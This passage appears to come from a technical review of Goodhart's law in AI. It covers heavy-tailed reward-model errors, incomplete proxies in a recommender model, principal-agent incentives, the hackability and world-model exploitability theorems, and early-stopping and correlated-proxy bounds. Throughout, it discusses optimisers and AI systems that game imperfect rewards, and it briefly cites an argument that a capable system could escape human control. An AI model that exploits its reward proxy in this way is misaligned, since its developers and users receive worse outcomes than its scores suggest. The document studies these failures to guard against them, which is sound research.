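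They tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. For random strings, the small model's scores also looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. They then used a search algorithm to look for strings that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the best of these for 1% of its answers would diverge from the base model by more than 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. This is decent evidence that these models don't have the heavy tails the theorem needs. But the tests measured scores rather than errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings.

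The finding makes the reversals observed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* puzzling. Kwa and colleagues prove that when target and error are independent and light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty raises the target without limit. They therefore suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on the target, though they mention heavier-tailed reward models as another possibility.

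Their reasoning is sound for ideal KL-penalised training. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\lambda M}$, where λ grows as the penalty weakens. This factor equals $e^{\lambda G}$ times $e^{\lambda X}$. An independent error therefore has no effect on the distribution of the target, and the expected target rises steadily with λ.

The reasoning doesn't apply to best-of-n, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also tested. The buggy grader's error is independent and light-tailed, yet quality falls between 150 and 2,600 draws. The theorem covers only the limit of endless optimisation, so it doesn't rule out a long decline before that limit.

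The two optimisers also give very different results with the buggy grader. Best-of-n with 150 draws moves 4.0 nats and reaches an expected quality of 2.3. The ideal KL-penalised policy, after moving 4.2 nats, gives inflated answers 70% of the time and has an expected quality of 0.08. It never makes quality fall, but nearly all of its early movement goes towards exploiting the bug, because that raises the score most per nat.

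### Errors that depend on the target

The main objection to these results is that real errors are rarely independent of the target. In the extremal mechanism, for example, the proxy becomes unreliable under unfamiliar conditions, where the options may also be systematically better or worse. Kwa and colleagues agree that independence "seems to be violated in practice" and show that weakening the assumption is difficult.

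In their counterexample, the target is standard normal. The error is zero when the target is beyond plus or minus 1, and otherwise it is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. This looks like an improvement on independent error, since it removes the noise from all the extreme options. With independent error of the same variance, the target would rise by a fifth of a point for each point of proxy, without limit. Here it levels off, because the highest scores nearly always go to mediocre options with large errors. (The paper gives the limiting value as 0. It is actually 1, since the noisy options closest to 1 need the least luck.)

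El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. At every value of the target, the error has mean zero and the same variance, so the usual summary statistics look harmless. But the error's tail gets heavier as the target gets worse. The highest proxy scores then come from the worst options, and the expected target falls without limit as selection for high proxy scores gets stronger.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* studies dependence more systematically and distinguishes four outcomes of endless optimisation. With "no Goodhart", the proxy stays correlated with the target among the top scorers, and the target approaches its maximum. In the "benign" case, that correlation fades to zero but the target still approaches its maximum. In the "weak" case, the target stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the "strong" case it falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead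 use "strong" for a negative correlation among the top scorers. Their power-law example is strong in that sense but weak in the later paper's, because the target ends up at its average of 0.5 rather than its minimum of 0.

Jointly normal variables are benign if the target has a larger variance than the error. The correlation between proxy and target fades among top scorers because options above a very high threshold have nearly the same score, so there is little variation in score to correlate with the target. A weak correlation there therefore doesn't mean that further optimisation is useless.

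The paper's example of a strong outcome has an exponential target with mean 1 and a Pareto error. The two are linked so that large errors occur mainly when the target is small. The chance that the error exceeds x, given a target of g, is

$$\exp\left(-g\,(z-1)\right), \qquad z = \left(\frac{x}{\eta}\right)^{b-1},$$

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. Multiplying by the target's density $e^{-g}$ gives $e^{-gz}$, so among options with an error above x, the target is exponential with mean 1/z. At very high scores nearly all of the proxy is error, and the expected target is approximately

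$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}.$$

With η = 1 and a threshold of 10, the expected target is about 0.01 when b is 3 and 0.001 when b is 4. A lighter error tail makes the target fall faster, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the results for independent errors.

The surprising result comes from measuring optimisation by the proxy score rather than by the fraction of options selected. The fraction of options with an error above x is also 1/z. So if we select the top 1% of options, the expected target is about 0.01, and if we select the top 0.1%, it is about 0.001, whatever the value of b (the approximation improves as the fraction gets smaller). For a given fraction, the weight of the tail makes no difference here, and the expected target falls entirely because large errors are linked to bad options.

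The error can depend on the target without anyone designing it to. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how much past recommendations shape what a user wants. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and the target had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate with the best proxy score had a target value of 986, while the highest target value among the candidates was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it illustrates how an error in modelling the user can be largest for the algorithm with the best proxy score.

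### Inferring a limit on AI from the theorems

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Nobody can write down everything people want from such a system, so the proxy will always have some error. Nobody can measure the error's tail either, because that would require a mathematical description of the target. They say a strong Goodhart effect can be avoided only if the error has a thinner tail than the target, which they think is unlikely because the error can grow in every direction that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They conclude that a strong effect is a "plausible default" and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, so developers should stop training early or restrict model size.

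Their claim about the turning point is well supported. Even in the toy example, a proxy that passes a test on 1,000 answers may start to fail after 150 draws, and the scores of the ordinary answers would not reveal it.

The "plausible default" is much less secure. Not knowing an error's tail is no evidence that the tail is heavy, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light tails. The error also doesn't always need a thinner tail than the target for the target to keep improving. If the two are normal and independent, the target rises with the proxy without limit even when the error has four times the target's variance. A heavy-tailed independent error only returns the target to where it started. For a system to work against its developers' intentions, large errors have to coincide with bad outcomes. Maier and colleagues support that link by arguing that optimisers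 sacrifice whatever the proxy omits. That argument is about trade-offs between goals and doesn't follow from the tail theorems.

One could argue for caution without relying on the default. Maier and colleagues believe that a sufficiently capable system could permanently escape human control. If so, even a modest chance of passing the turning point might justify stopping early. That argument depends on how likely and how bad the loss of control would be, and on what people would give up by stopping. None of these can be calculated from M = G + X.

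## Theory: goals that compete for the same resources

A proxy can fail even if every measurement is exact and no extreme values turn up. For example, a school with a fixed number of teaching hours can raise its mathematics results by cutting music. If the school is judged on mathematics alone, it isn't penalised for the cut. Maier and colleagues argue for limiting optimisation partly because of trade-offs like this.

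### A recommender with four goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy depends on only J of them. The human always prefers more of every attribute, but all attributes use up a shared resource, so the only available states s are those with C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases in every attribute. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, $b_i$.

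The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers settle on revenue plus engagement quality as the proxy.

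Suppose all the floors are zero and the system starts with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. If the recommender raises the first two attributes together and lowers the other two together, it passes through these states:

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
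| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early trades raise utility because resource use grows with the square of each attribute, so an attribute at a low level takes little of the resource to increase. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13. Past the halfway point the trades lower utility, and the last lowers it most. Between the final two rows, the proxy rises by 1% and utility falls by 12%.

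### How far the omitted attributes fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers any continuous proxy that increases in each of the attributes it includes. If full optimisation of that proxy converges to a state s\*, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every omitted attribute } k.$$

If diversity settled above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise revenue. That would increase the proxy, so the robot would not have finished optimising. The omitted attributes therefore end up at their floors, but this doesn't show whether the human is worse off, since the human might be quite comfortable with those levels.

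The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm. Take any level of utility u, however low, and consider the states that are both available and at least that good:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}.$$

If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, then optimising any incomplete proxy of this kind eventually pushes utility down to u or below, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Compactness here roughly means that nobody can keep raising or lowering any attribute forever without reaching a state that is either unavailable or has utility below u.

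The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score in the set, which exists because the set is compact. From there, if the floor is low enough, the robot can lower an omitted attribute a little and raise an included one. The resulting score is higher than that of any state in the set, so a robot that fully optimises the proxy must end up outside the set, where utility is below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set is not compact for some u, there is a proxy that the robot can fully optimise while utility keeps returning to at least u.

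They present the recommender as an instance of this theorem, but it only partly fits. A diversity of −3 would use as much of the resource as a diversity of 3, so the recommender gains nothing by going below zero and the damage stops at 14.1. For unlimited harm, take two attributes x and y that can add up to at most zero, with

$$U = -e^{-x} - e^{-y}.$$

Each unit lost now reduces utility by more than the one before. With x as the proxy, utility is −2 when both attributes are zero, about −20 when x is 3 and y is −3, and about −22,000 when x is 10 and y is −10. If utility were x + y, the gains would offset the losses, utility would stay at zero however far the robot went, and the set would not be compact.

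### Dropping the assumptions

These results require a binding constraint. A recommender that starts at (1, 1, 5, 5) uses only 52 of its 100 units, so it can reach (5, 5, 5, 5) without giving anything up. The harm starts only once it has used all 100 units. Growth in the resource can also outweigh the neglect. If the optimiser's work enlarged the resource from 100 to 400, the same proxy would end at (14.1, 14.1, 0, 0), with a utility of 28.3. That is higher than any utility available before, though well below the 40 that the larger resource allows.

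The proofs also require a proxy that always increases with the attributes it includes. If the designers stop giving credit for revenue or engagement above 5, going past (5, 5, 5, 5) doesn't improve the recommender's score, but (5, 5, 0, 0) scores just as well. The omitted attributes must also use some of the shared resource, because lowering an attribute that uses none frees nothing for raising the proxy.

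High floors limit the damage. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below 3, full optimisation ends with a utility of 18.8, and any floor above 1 leaves people better off than at the start. Someone has to enforce the floor, but that only requires noticing when an attribute gets too low, which may be easier than measuring it precisely.

The number of omitted attributes also matters. With zero floors, a proxy that includes one attribute ends at a utility of 10, two at 14.1 and three at 17.3. Adding diversity to the recommender's proxy would therefore keep utility above its starting point of 16, even with well-being at zero.

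### Updating the proxy

The last assumption is that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax it by letting the human replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This doesn't help against a robot that might waste resources, because such a robot could destroy much diversity for a negligible gain in revenue. The strategy with the best worst case is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from the attributes the proxy omits only what it needs to raise the proxy.

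The human then has to choose which attributes to include. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the recommender this equals $1/(2s_i)$, so at the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity. They prove that if the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes, with the right trade-offs between them, small enough increases in the proxy also increase utility. Revenue and engagement were the right attributes to include at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and the human should stop the robot.

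Another approach is to forbid the robot from changing the omitted attributes. This prevents the reversal, but in this example it also prevents any progress, because diversity and well-being at 7 leave no resources to spare. Combining the two approaches works much better. At each step, the human includes only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and freezes the others. With revenue and diversity in the proxy, the recommender moves from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 1, 5, 7), and utility rises to 18. With engagement and well-being, it then reaches (5, 5, 5, 5). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best available state if utility is concave and the constraint is convex.

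This is hard for the human, who must know how valuable a little more well-being would be, even though the designers left well-being out because it was so hard to measure. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to how often the human checks, and it must not interfere with the updates. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could make this easier for the human by asking about outcomes it is unsure of, or by learning from its environment what the designer wants.

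### Paying people for what can be measured

Economists studied a very similar problem in employment decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how to pay somebody whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

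Let $t_1$ be a teacher's effort on basic skills, which the school can measure, and $t_2$ the effort on higher-order thinking, which it can't. B is the value of the teaching and C is its personal cost to the teacher. Subscripts denote derivatives, so $B_1$ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills. If we ignore the risk that random measurement error adds to the teacher's pay, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

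$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

The teacher isn't paid for $t_2$, so they choose the level that makes $C_2$ zero. For each extra unit of $t_1$, they must change $t_2$ by $-C_{12}/C_{22}$ to keep $C_2$ at zero. The formula is therefore the value of the extra measured effort minus the value of the effort it displaces.

If an extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of equally valuable teaching, the bonus should be half of what the hour is worth. If the two kinds of teaching are complements, so that an hour on one makes the other easier, the bonus should be larger than the value of the measured hour alone. The formula can give a negative bonus for a useful task if that task displaces enough of something better.

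Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where the best bonus is zero. A homeowner wants a builder to finish on time and pay attention to detail, and the work is worthless without that attention. The builder has a limited amount of attention to divide between the two. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all of it away from the details, so a fixed wage is best even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that the builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it as the homeowner likes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell don't assume of the robot in their model.

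Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer who wants stronger incentives can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the first worker doesn't draw effort away from the other tasks. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) shows that an employer can also benefit from appointing a manager who is biased towards the activity that is harder to measure.

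Some firms seem to avoid strong incentives where measurement is patchy. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of each extra sale, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They argue that franchisees have a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value because they own it, while a manager on commission might neglect it. This fits the theory but doesn't show that a bonus would have done harm, which field studies would need to test. It also suggests a selection effect, because if employers avoid bonuses where they would backfire, the schemes we observe will do better than schemes chosen at random.

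Bonuses can work very well when a job consists of one task that is easy to monitor. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, cites Lazear's study of a car windscreen company whose installers' output rose after it switched from salaries to piece rates. Gibbons treats this as an exception because few jobs are so narrowly defined.

### The angle between the measure and the value

A linear model shows how much a distorted measure costs. Let the vector a list a worker's effort on each task. The work is worth f·a to the employer, the measure records g·a, and the effort costs the worker |a|²/2. The employer pays a bonus of b per unit of the measure. The worker maximises

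$$b\,g\cdot a - \tfrac{1}{2}|a|^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives a = bg. A larger bonus gets more effort out of the worker but never changes how the worker divides it between tasks. The payments cancel out between the two parties, so their joint surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort:

$$S(b) = b\,f\cdot g - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2|g|^2.$$

This is largest when

$$b^* = \frac{f\cdot g}{|g|^2}, \qquad S(b^*) = \frac{(f\cdot g)^2}{2|g|^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}|f|^2\cos^2\theta,$$

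where θ is the angle between f and g. A perfectly aligned measure would give a surplus of |f|²/2, so the best bonus on a distorted measure achieves a fraction cos²θ of what is possible. That is half at 45 degrees and a quarter at 60. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, derives this fraction by adapting an index of Baker's. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk, and the angle captures the first.

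Suppose two tasks are equally valuable but the measure records only one, so f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0). The best bonus is 1, which gives a surplus of 0.5 instead of the ideal 1. With a bonus of 2, the worker produces a value of 2 at a cost of 2, so the surplus is zero, and with a bonus of 3 it is −1.5. In general, the surplus turns negative once the bonus exceeds twice its best level.

A perfect measure has this turning point too, so distortion isn't the cause. A large enough bonus makes people work harder than the results are worth. The angle determines how much surplus can be gained before the turning point. Whether this counts as a reversal depends on the target. The surplus rises and then falls as the bonus grows, but the value of the work alone equals b f·g, which keeps rising as long as the angle is less than 90 degrees.

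This version of the model assumes that effort on one task doesn't make another task harder or easier. Budde relaxes the assumption with an example in which the measure counts two tasks equally but only one is valuable. The measure can achieve half of the ideal surplus if the tasks are independent, and three-quarters if they are complements to the degree he assumes. If they competed to the same degree, his formula would give a quarter. Efforts here are changes from the worker's usual level, so they can be negative.

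The angle is also a better guide than the correlation between measure and value. Gibbons, drawing on Baker's work, gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price. The business cycle moves both, so they may be highly correlated, but a manager paid on earnings has no incentive to take actions that benefit the firm only in the long run.

### How complete and how accurate the proxy has to be

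The recommender's outcome depends on the same kind of angle. If its proxy is a weighted sum of the attributes, full optimisation leads to a utility of 20 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the proxy's weights and the correct, equal weights. Here cos θ is 0.71, while the cosine of the angle between the starting allocation and the equal weights is 0.8. Full optimisation makes things worse because the starting allocation is already closer to the ideal than the one the proxy favours. From a worse start, such as (1, 1, 1, 9.8), fully optimising the same proxy would raise utility from 12.8 to 14.1.

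A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail if its weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes a restaurant agent with accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many poor meals. The paper proves that, for some weighting of the two attributes, the agent's best choice is to sacrifice satisfaction completely. The proof doesn't show that a designer is likely to choose such a weighting.

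The recommender tolerates very inaccurate weights. If its proxy gives diversity and well-being half their proper weight, full optimisation reaches a utility of 19.0 out of 20. With a seventh of their proper weight, it matches the starting utility, and with a tenth it reaches 15.5. This tolerance comes from the shape of the constraint, under which each further increase in an attribute requires giving up more of the others. By contrast, in the earlier example where x and y can add up to at most zero, a proxy of x + 0.9y gains 0.1 for every unit moved from y to x, so the robot keeps moving units until y reaches its floor.

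Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to AI. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, only some of which the developer evaluates. It gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to the developer's real objective. They prove that unevaluated qualities never get more effort than is ideal, and that the overall result falls short of the ideal. They conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

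The shortfall can be small, however. If quality is the square root of effort and the budget is 100, their model can reproduce the recommender, with a weight of 1 − λ on the omitted attributes. An agent with λ = 0.5 then loses only 5% of the achievable utility. The theorem also compares the result with the ideal rather than the starting point, so it doesn't predict a reversal.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 qualities to evaluate and a hundred create at least 5,050. A developer who can run ten checks per tool could cover all 55 qualities with ten tools, but less than a fifth of the 5,050 with a hundred. This calculation counts every quality equally, although some may matter very little. Some unchecked qualities may also improve along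 with the checked ones, which Wang and Huang accept would weaken the distortion.

They argue that one overall score could not solve this, because a single number provides only one dimension of feedback. But the developer's objective in their model is itself a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort ideally. A single score can therefore be harmless if its weights are close enough to the developer's.

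## Theory: theorems about reward functions and capable agents

In the models of the previous section, an agent divides up its resources once. Many AI systems instead make a long series of decisions, each of which affects their later options. Several theorems describe what can go wrong when such a system has an imperfect objective. Most of them establish only that at least one possible policy fails, not that failure is likely, although people sometimes cite them to argue that proxy failure is inevitable.

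### Markov decision processes

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. For a household robot, a state might record where the robot is and which rooms are dirty. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward t steps in the future counts for $\gamma^t$ times its size. A policy's value, J, is its expected total discounted reward.

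Let $\eta^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, again counting later visits for less. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The policy determines the visit counts η, and the reward function R sets their weights. A proxy and a target are therefore two sets of weights on the same visit counts.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a target "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, with

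$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{target}}(\pi') < J_{\text{target}}(\pi).$$

Switching from π to π′ would then raise the proxy and lower the target. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is better by the target, but it never scores the worse one higher.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, this proxy is unhackable. It ranks one plan above another only if the first cleans more of the two rooms that count, and the kitchen is worth only one point, so the higher-ranked plan is never worse for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the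 owner.

The first proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Plan A cleans the kitchen every time and the attic half the time, so it scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the target. Plan B always cleans the attic and never the kitchen, so it scores 1 on both. Plan B therefore scores higher on the proxy, even though the owner prefers Plan A.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is nearly universal. Their theorem applies if the available policies contain an open set, which roughly means that the agent can slightly adjust the action probabilities of at least one policy in every possible direction. An unhackable proxy must then rank all the policies exactly as the target does, unless the proxy or the target ranks them all equal. This is because a policy's proxy value and target value are both linear in its visit counts. If the two sets of weights point in different directions,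 some small change in the visit counts raises one value and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered, because those policies also contain an open set.

The result for finite sets of policies is more encouraging. Skalse and colleagues prove that every target has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the target without ranking them all equal. One way to find such a proxy is to gradually change the target's weights towards weights that would reverse some ranking, and stop as soon as two policies that the target ranks differently become tied. Policies must tie before they can swap places, so this proxy does not reverse any of the target's rankings.

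*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem, which fails when there are only two policies. A proxy can then only rank them as the target does, reverse them or tie them, so it is either equivalent to the target, hackable or useless. More generally, the theorem fails whenever all the policies' visit counts lie on a single line. It holds for every other finite set of policies.

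Even when an unhackable proxy exists, a sensible simplification may be hackable. If a clean attic is worth 1 point, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, a proxy that counts clean rooms is hackable even without randomness. It scores a clean attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 points, higher than a clean kitchen, worth 3.

Some infinite sets of policies contain no open set, and Skalse and colleagues describe one that allows an unhackable proxy and one that doesn't. The set of policies a language model can represent probably contains no open set either, because the model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are texts it might have to answer. The linear argument still suggests that most proxies for language models are hackable, because a proxy is hackable if even one small change to the parameters raises the proxy and lowers the target.

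### Why a hackable proxy may be harmless

Suppose the robot's proxy gives the attic and the bedroom their correct weight of 1 but gives the kitchen 0.99. This proxy is hackable, since it scores cleaning the attic 99.5% of the time higher than cleaning the kitchen every time. But the target can never fall by more than 0.01 points while the proxy rises, and a robot that fully optimises the proxy cleans all three rooms, as the owner wants.

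The definition also counts reversals that optimisation is very unlikely to reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, which would score badly on a dishwashing proxy and well on human values. This makes the proxy hackable, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find such a policy during training. They worry more about simple policies with a low proxy score and a high target value. An agent could find one of these early, leading its designers to trust the proxy, and then abandon that policy as optimisation continued.

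Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions "cannot be safely optimized", which follows only if "safely" means that no reversal is possible anywhere. They call their own definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their practical advice, to test a policy before deploying it, makes sense without the stronger conclusion.

### Wrong beliefs about the world

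An agent with the right reward function can still mispredict what its actions will do. Many systems plan with a world model, which predicts the next state after each action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls such a model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly, or the policies all do equally well in the model or all do equally well in reality.

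This result needs a different proof because a wrong world model changes the visit counts themselves. The proof compares the directions in which predicted value and real value rise fastest. If these directions ever differ, a small step can raise predicted value while lowering real value; otherwise, the two rankings must be identical.

For finite sets of policies, the paper finds no equivalent of Skalse and colleagues' encouraging theorem. Its counterexample is a set of three policies that every possible world model ranks in the same order. This rules out an imperfect but unexploitable model only because no model can get the ranking wrong. The example therefore doesn't show that exploitation is hard to avoid in finite sets, and the paper doesn't establish when it can be avoided.

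The paper also limits how large the reversals can be. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and that the model's predicted probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ in total variation distance (the largest error in the probability of any set of states). Count a reversal only if both the predicted gain and the real loss exceed some tolerance ε. No such reversal can occur as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

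$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a tolerance of 1 and a model off by at most 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model a hundred times as accurate. If the designer accepts a tolerance of 10 over the longer horizon, a model about nine times as accurate is enough. This result is more useful in practice than knowing that some reversal exists, because it relates the possible damage to quantities a designer might be able to estimate.

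### Where a reversal begins

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies the path an optimiser takes. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are visit counts, which measure how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never act at random. The proxy and the target are each a direction through this solid. Each face is where a visit count reaches its minimum of zero, so a policy on a face never takes some action in some state.

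A walker in a fenced field illustrates what happens at a face. The proxy is how far north the walker gets, and the target is how far they get in a direction 60 degrees east of north. The walker heads due north, and each metre adds half a metre to the target. Then they reach a fence that runs 60 degrees west of north, and they can only get further north by following it. Each metre along the fence adds half a metre to the proxy but takes half a metre off the target.

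If the target's direction were only 20 degrees east of north, following the fence would still increase the target by 0.17 metres for every metre walked. Whether a face causes a reversal therefore depends on both its own angle and the angle between proxy and target. An optimiser that always takes the steepest available route may meet many faces. Its proxy gain per unit of distance never increases, so its path turns further from the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues argue that this makes reversals more likely as optimisation continues.

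They tested how often reversals happen in randomly generated environments, including grids, cliffs, trees and processes with random transition probabilities. For each environment they drew a random target and a second random reward function, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The target reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results. Reversals were more likely when the angle between proxy and target was large, and less severe when the agent gave little weight to future reward.

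Karwowski and colleagues describe reversal as common but not universal. The 19.3% includes falls of any size, and it depends on the mix of proxies, which ranged from close copies of the target to nearly unrelated functions. These proxies were made by blending the target with random numbers. People don't choose proxies that way, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real proxies fail. The remaining 80.7% can include shortfalls and plateaus.

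The geometry leads to a rule for stopping early. Suppose the designers know that the angle between proxy and target is at most θ. They should stop at the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin\theta\,\|R_{\text{proxy}}\|.$$

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance, and $\|R_{\text{proxy}}\|$ is the largest possible gain per unit when no face is in the way. When the ratio of the first to the second drops below sin θ, the next step could be more than 90 degrees from the target's direction. The walker's gain falls to 0.5 at the fence, which is below sin 60° = 0.87, so they stop under this rule. With a known limit of 20 degrees, sin θ is 0.34, so they correctly continue.

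The rule prevented every reversal in the experiments, but it gave up about 10% of the target's value on average in the environments with random transitions, and about 44% in the cliff environments. This loss arises because the designers know the size of the angle but not its direction. If the walker's target were 60 degrees west of north, following the fence would be ideal, but the rule would still stop them. The rule also offers no protection if the designers underestimate the angle.

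### Proxies that agree with the target in familiar situations

Designers often trust a proxy because it agreed with the target on behaviour they have already seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) starts from this observation and assumes that proxy and target have a positive correlation r across the states and actions visited by a reference policy, such as current practice. Proxy and target can differ in any way in situations that the reference policy never visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) summarises and extends this work.

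Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the target than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. For example, optimising the cleaning proxy with a weight of 0.99 doesn't count as hacking, because it leaves every room clean. The definition also ignores reversals that end above the starting utility. The recommender in the previous section counts as hacking because its utility started at 16, reached 20 and ended at 14.1, but it would not count if it had ended at 17.

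To prevent hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise policies for moving away from the reference policy's visits. They measure the movement with the χ² divergence. For each state and action, divide the new visit frequency by the old one, subtract 1 and square the result, then average over the old visits. A policy that visits half of the old situations twice as often and drops the rest has a χ² of 1. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, their penalty corresponds to the bound

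$$\text{target gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right).$$

This holds because the proxy is the sum of a part that follows the target and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so changing the visits can raise its average by at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If the proxy gains more than this, some of the gain must come from the part that follows the target.

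This bound is closely related to Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule. If r is the cosine of an angle θ, then $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is sin θ, so both require the proxy to gain more than sin θ per unit of movement. The stopping rule applies this test to each step, and the bound applies it to the whole distance from the reference policy.

The guarantee is weak when the correlation is low. The proxy gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With a correlation of 0.4, it must reach 92% of that maximum before the bound guarantees any improvement, compared with 44% for a correlation of 0.9. If a policy does something the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite, so there is no guarantee, although new behaviour is often the reason for optimising.

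Some changes to a policy produce a large χ² divergence but very little KL divergence. The policy in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that gave one-in-a-million answers 1% of the time had a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, but a χ² divergence of about 100.

Liu and colleagues take a more cautious approach. For each policy they work out the worst target that is consistent with the correlation, and then choose the policy whose worst case is best. In the same units, their bound is

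$$\text{target gain} \;\ge\; r\,(\text{proxy gain}) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\text{proxy gain})^2}.$$

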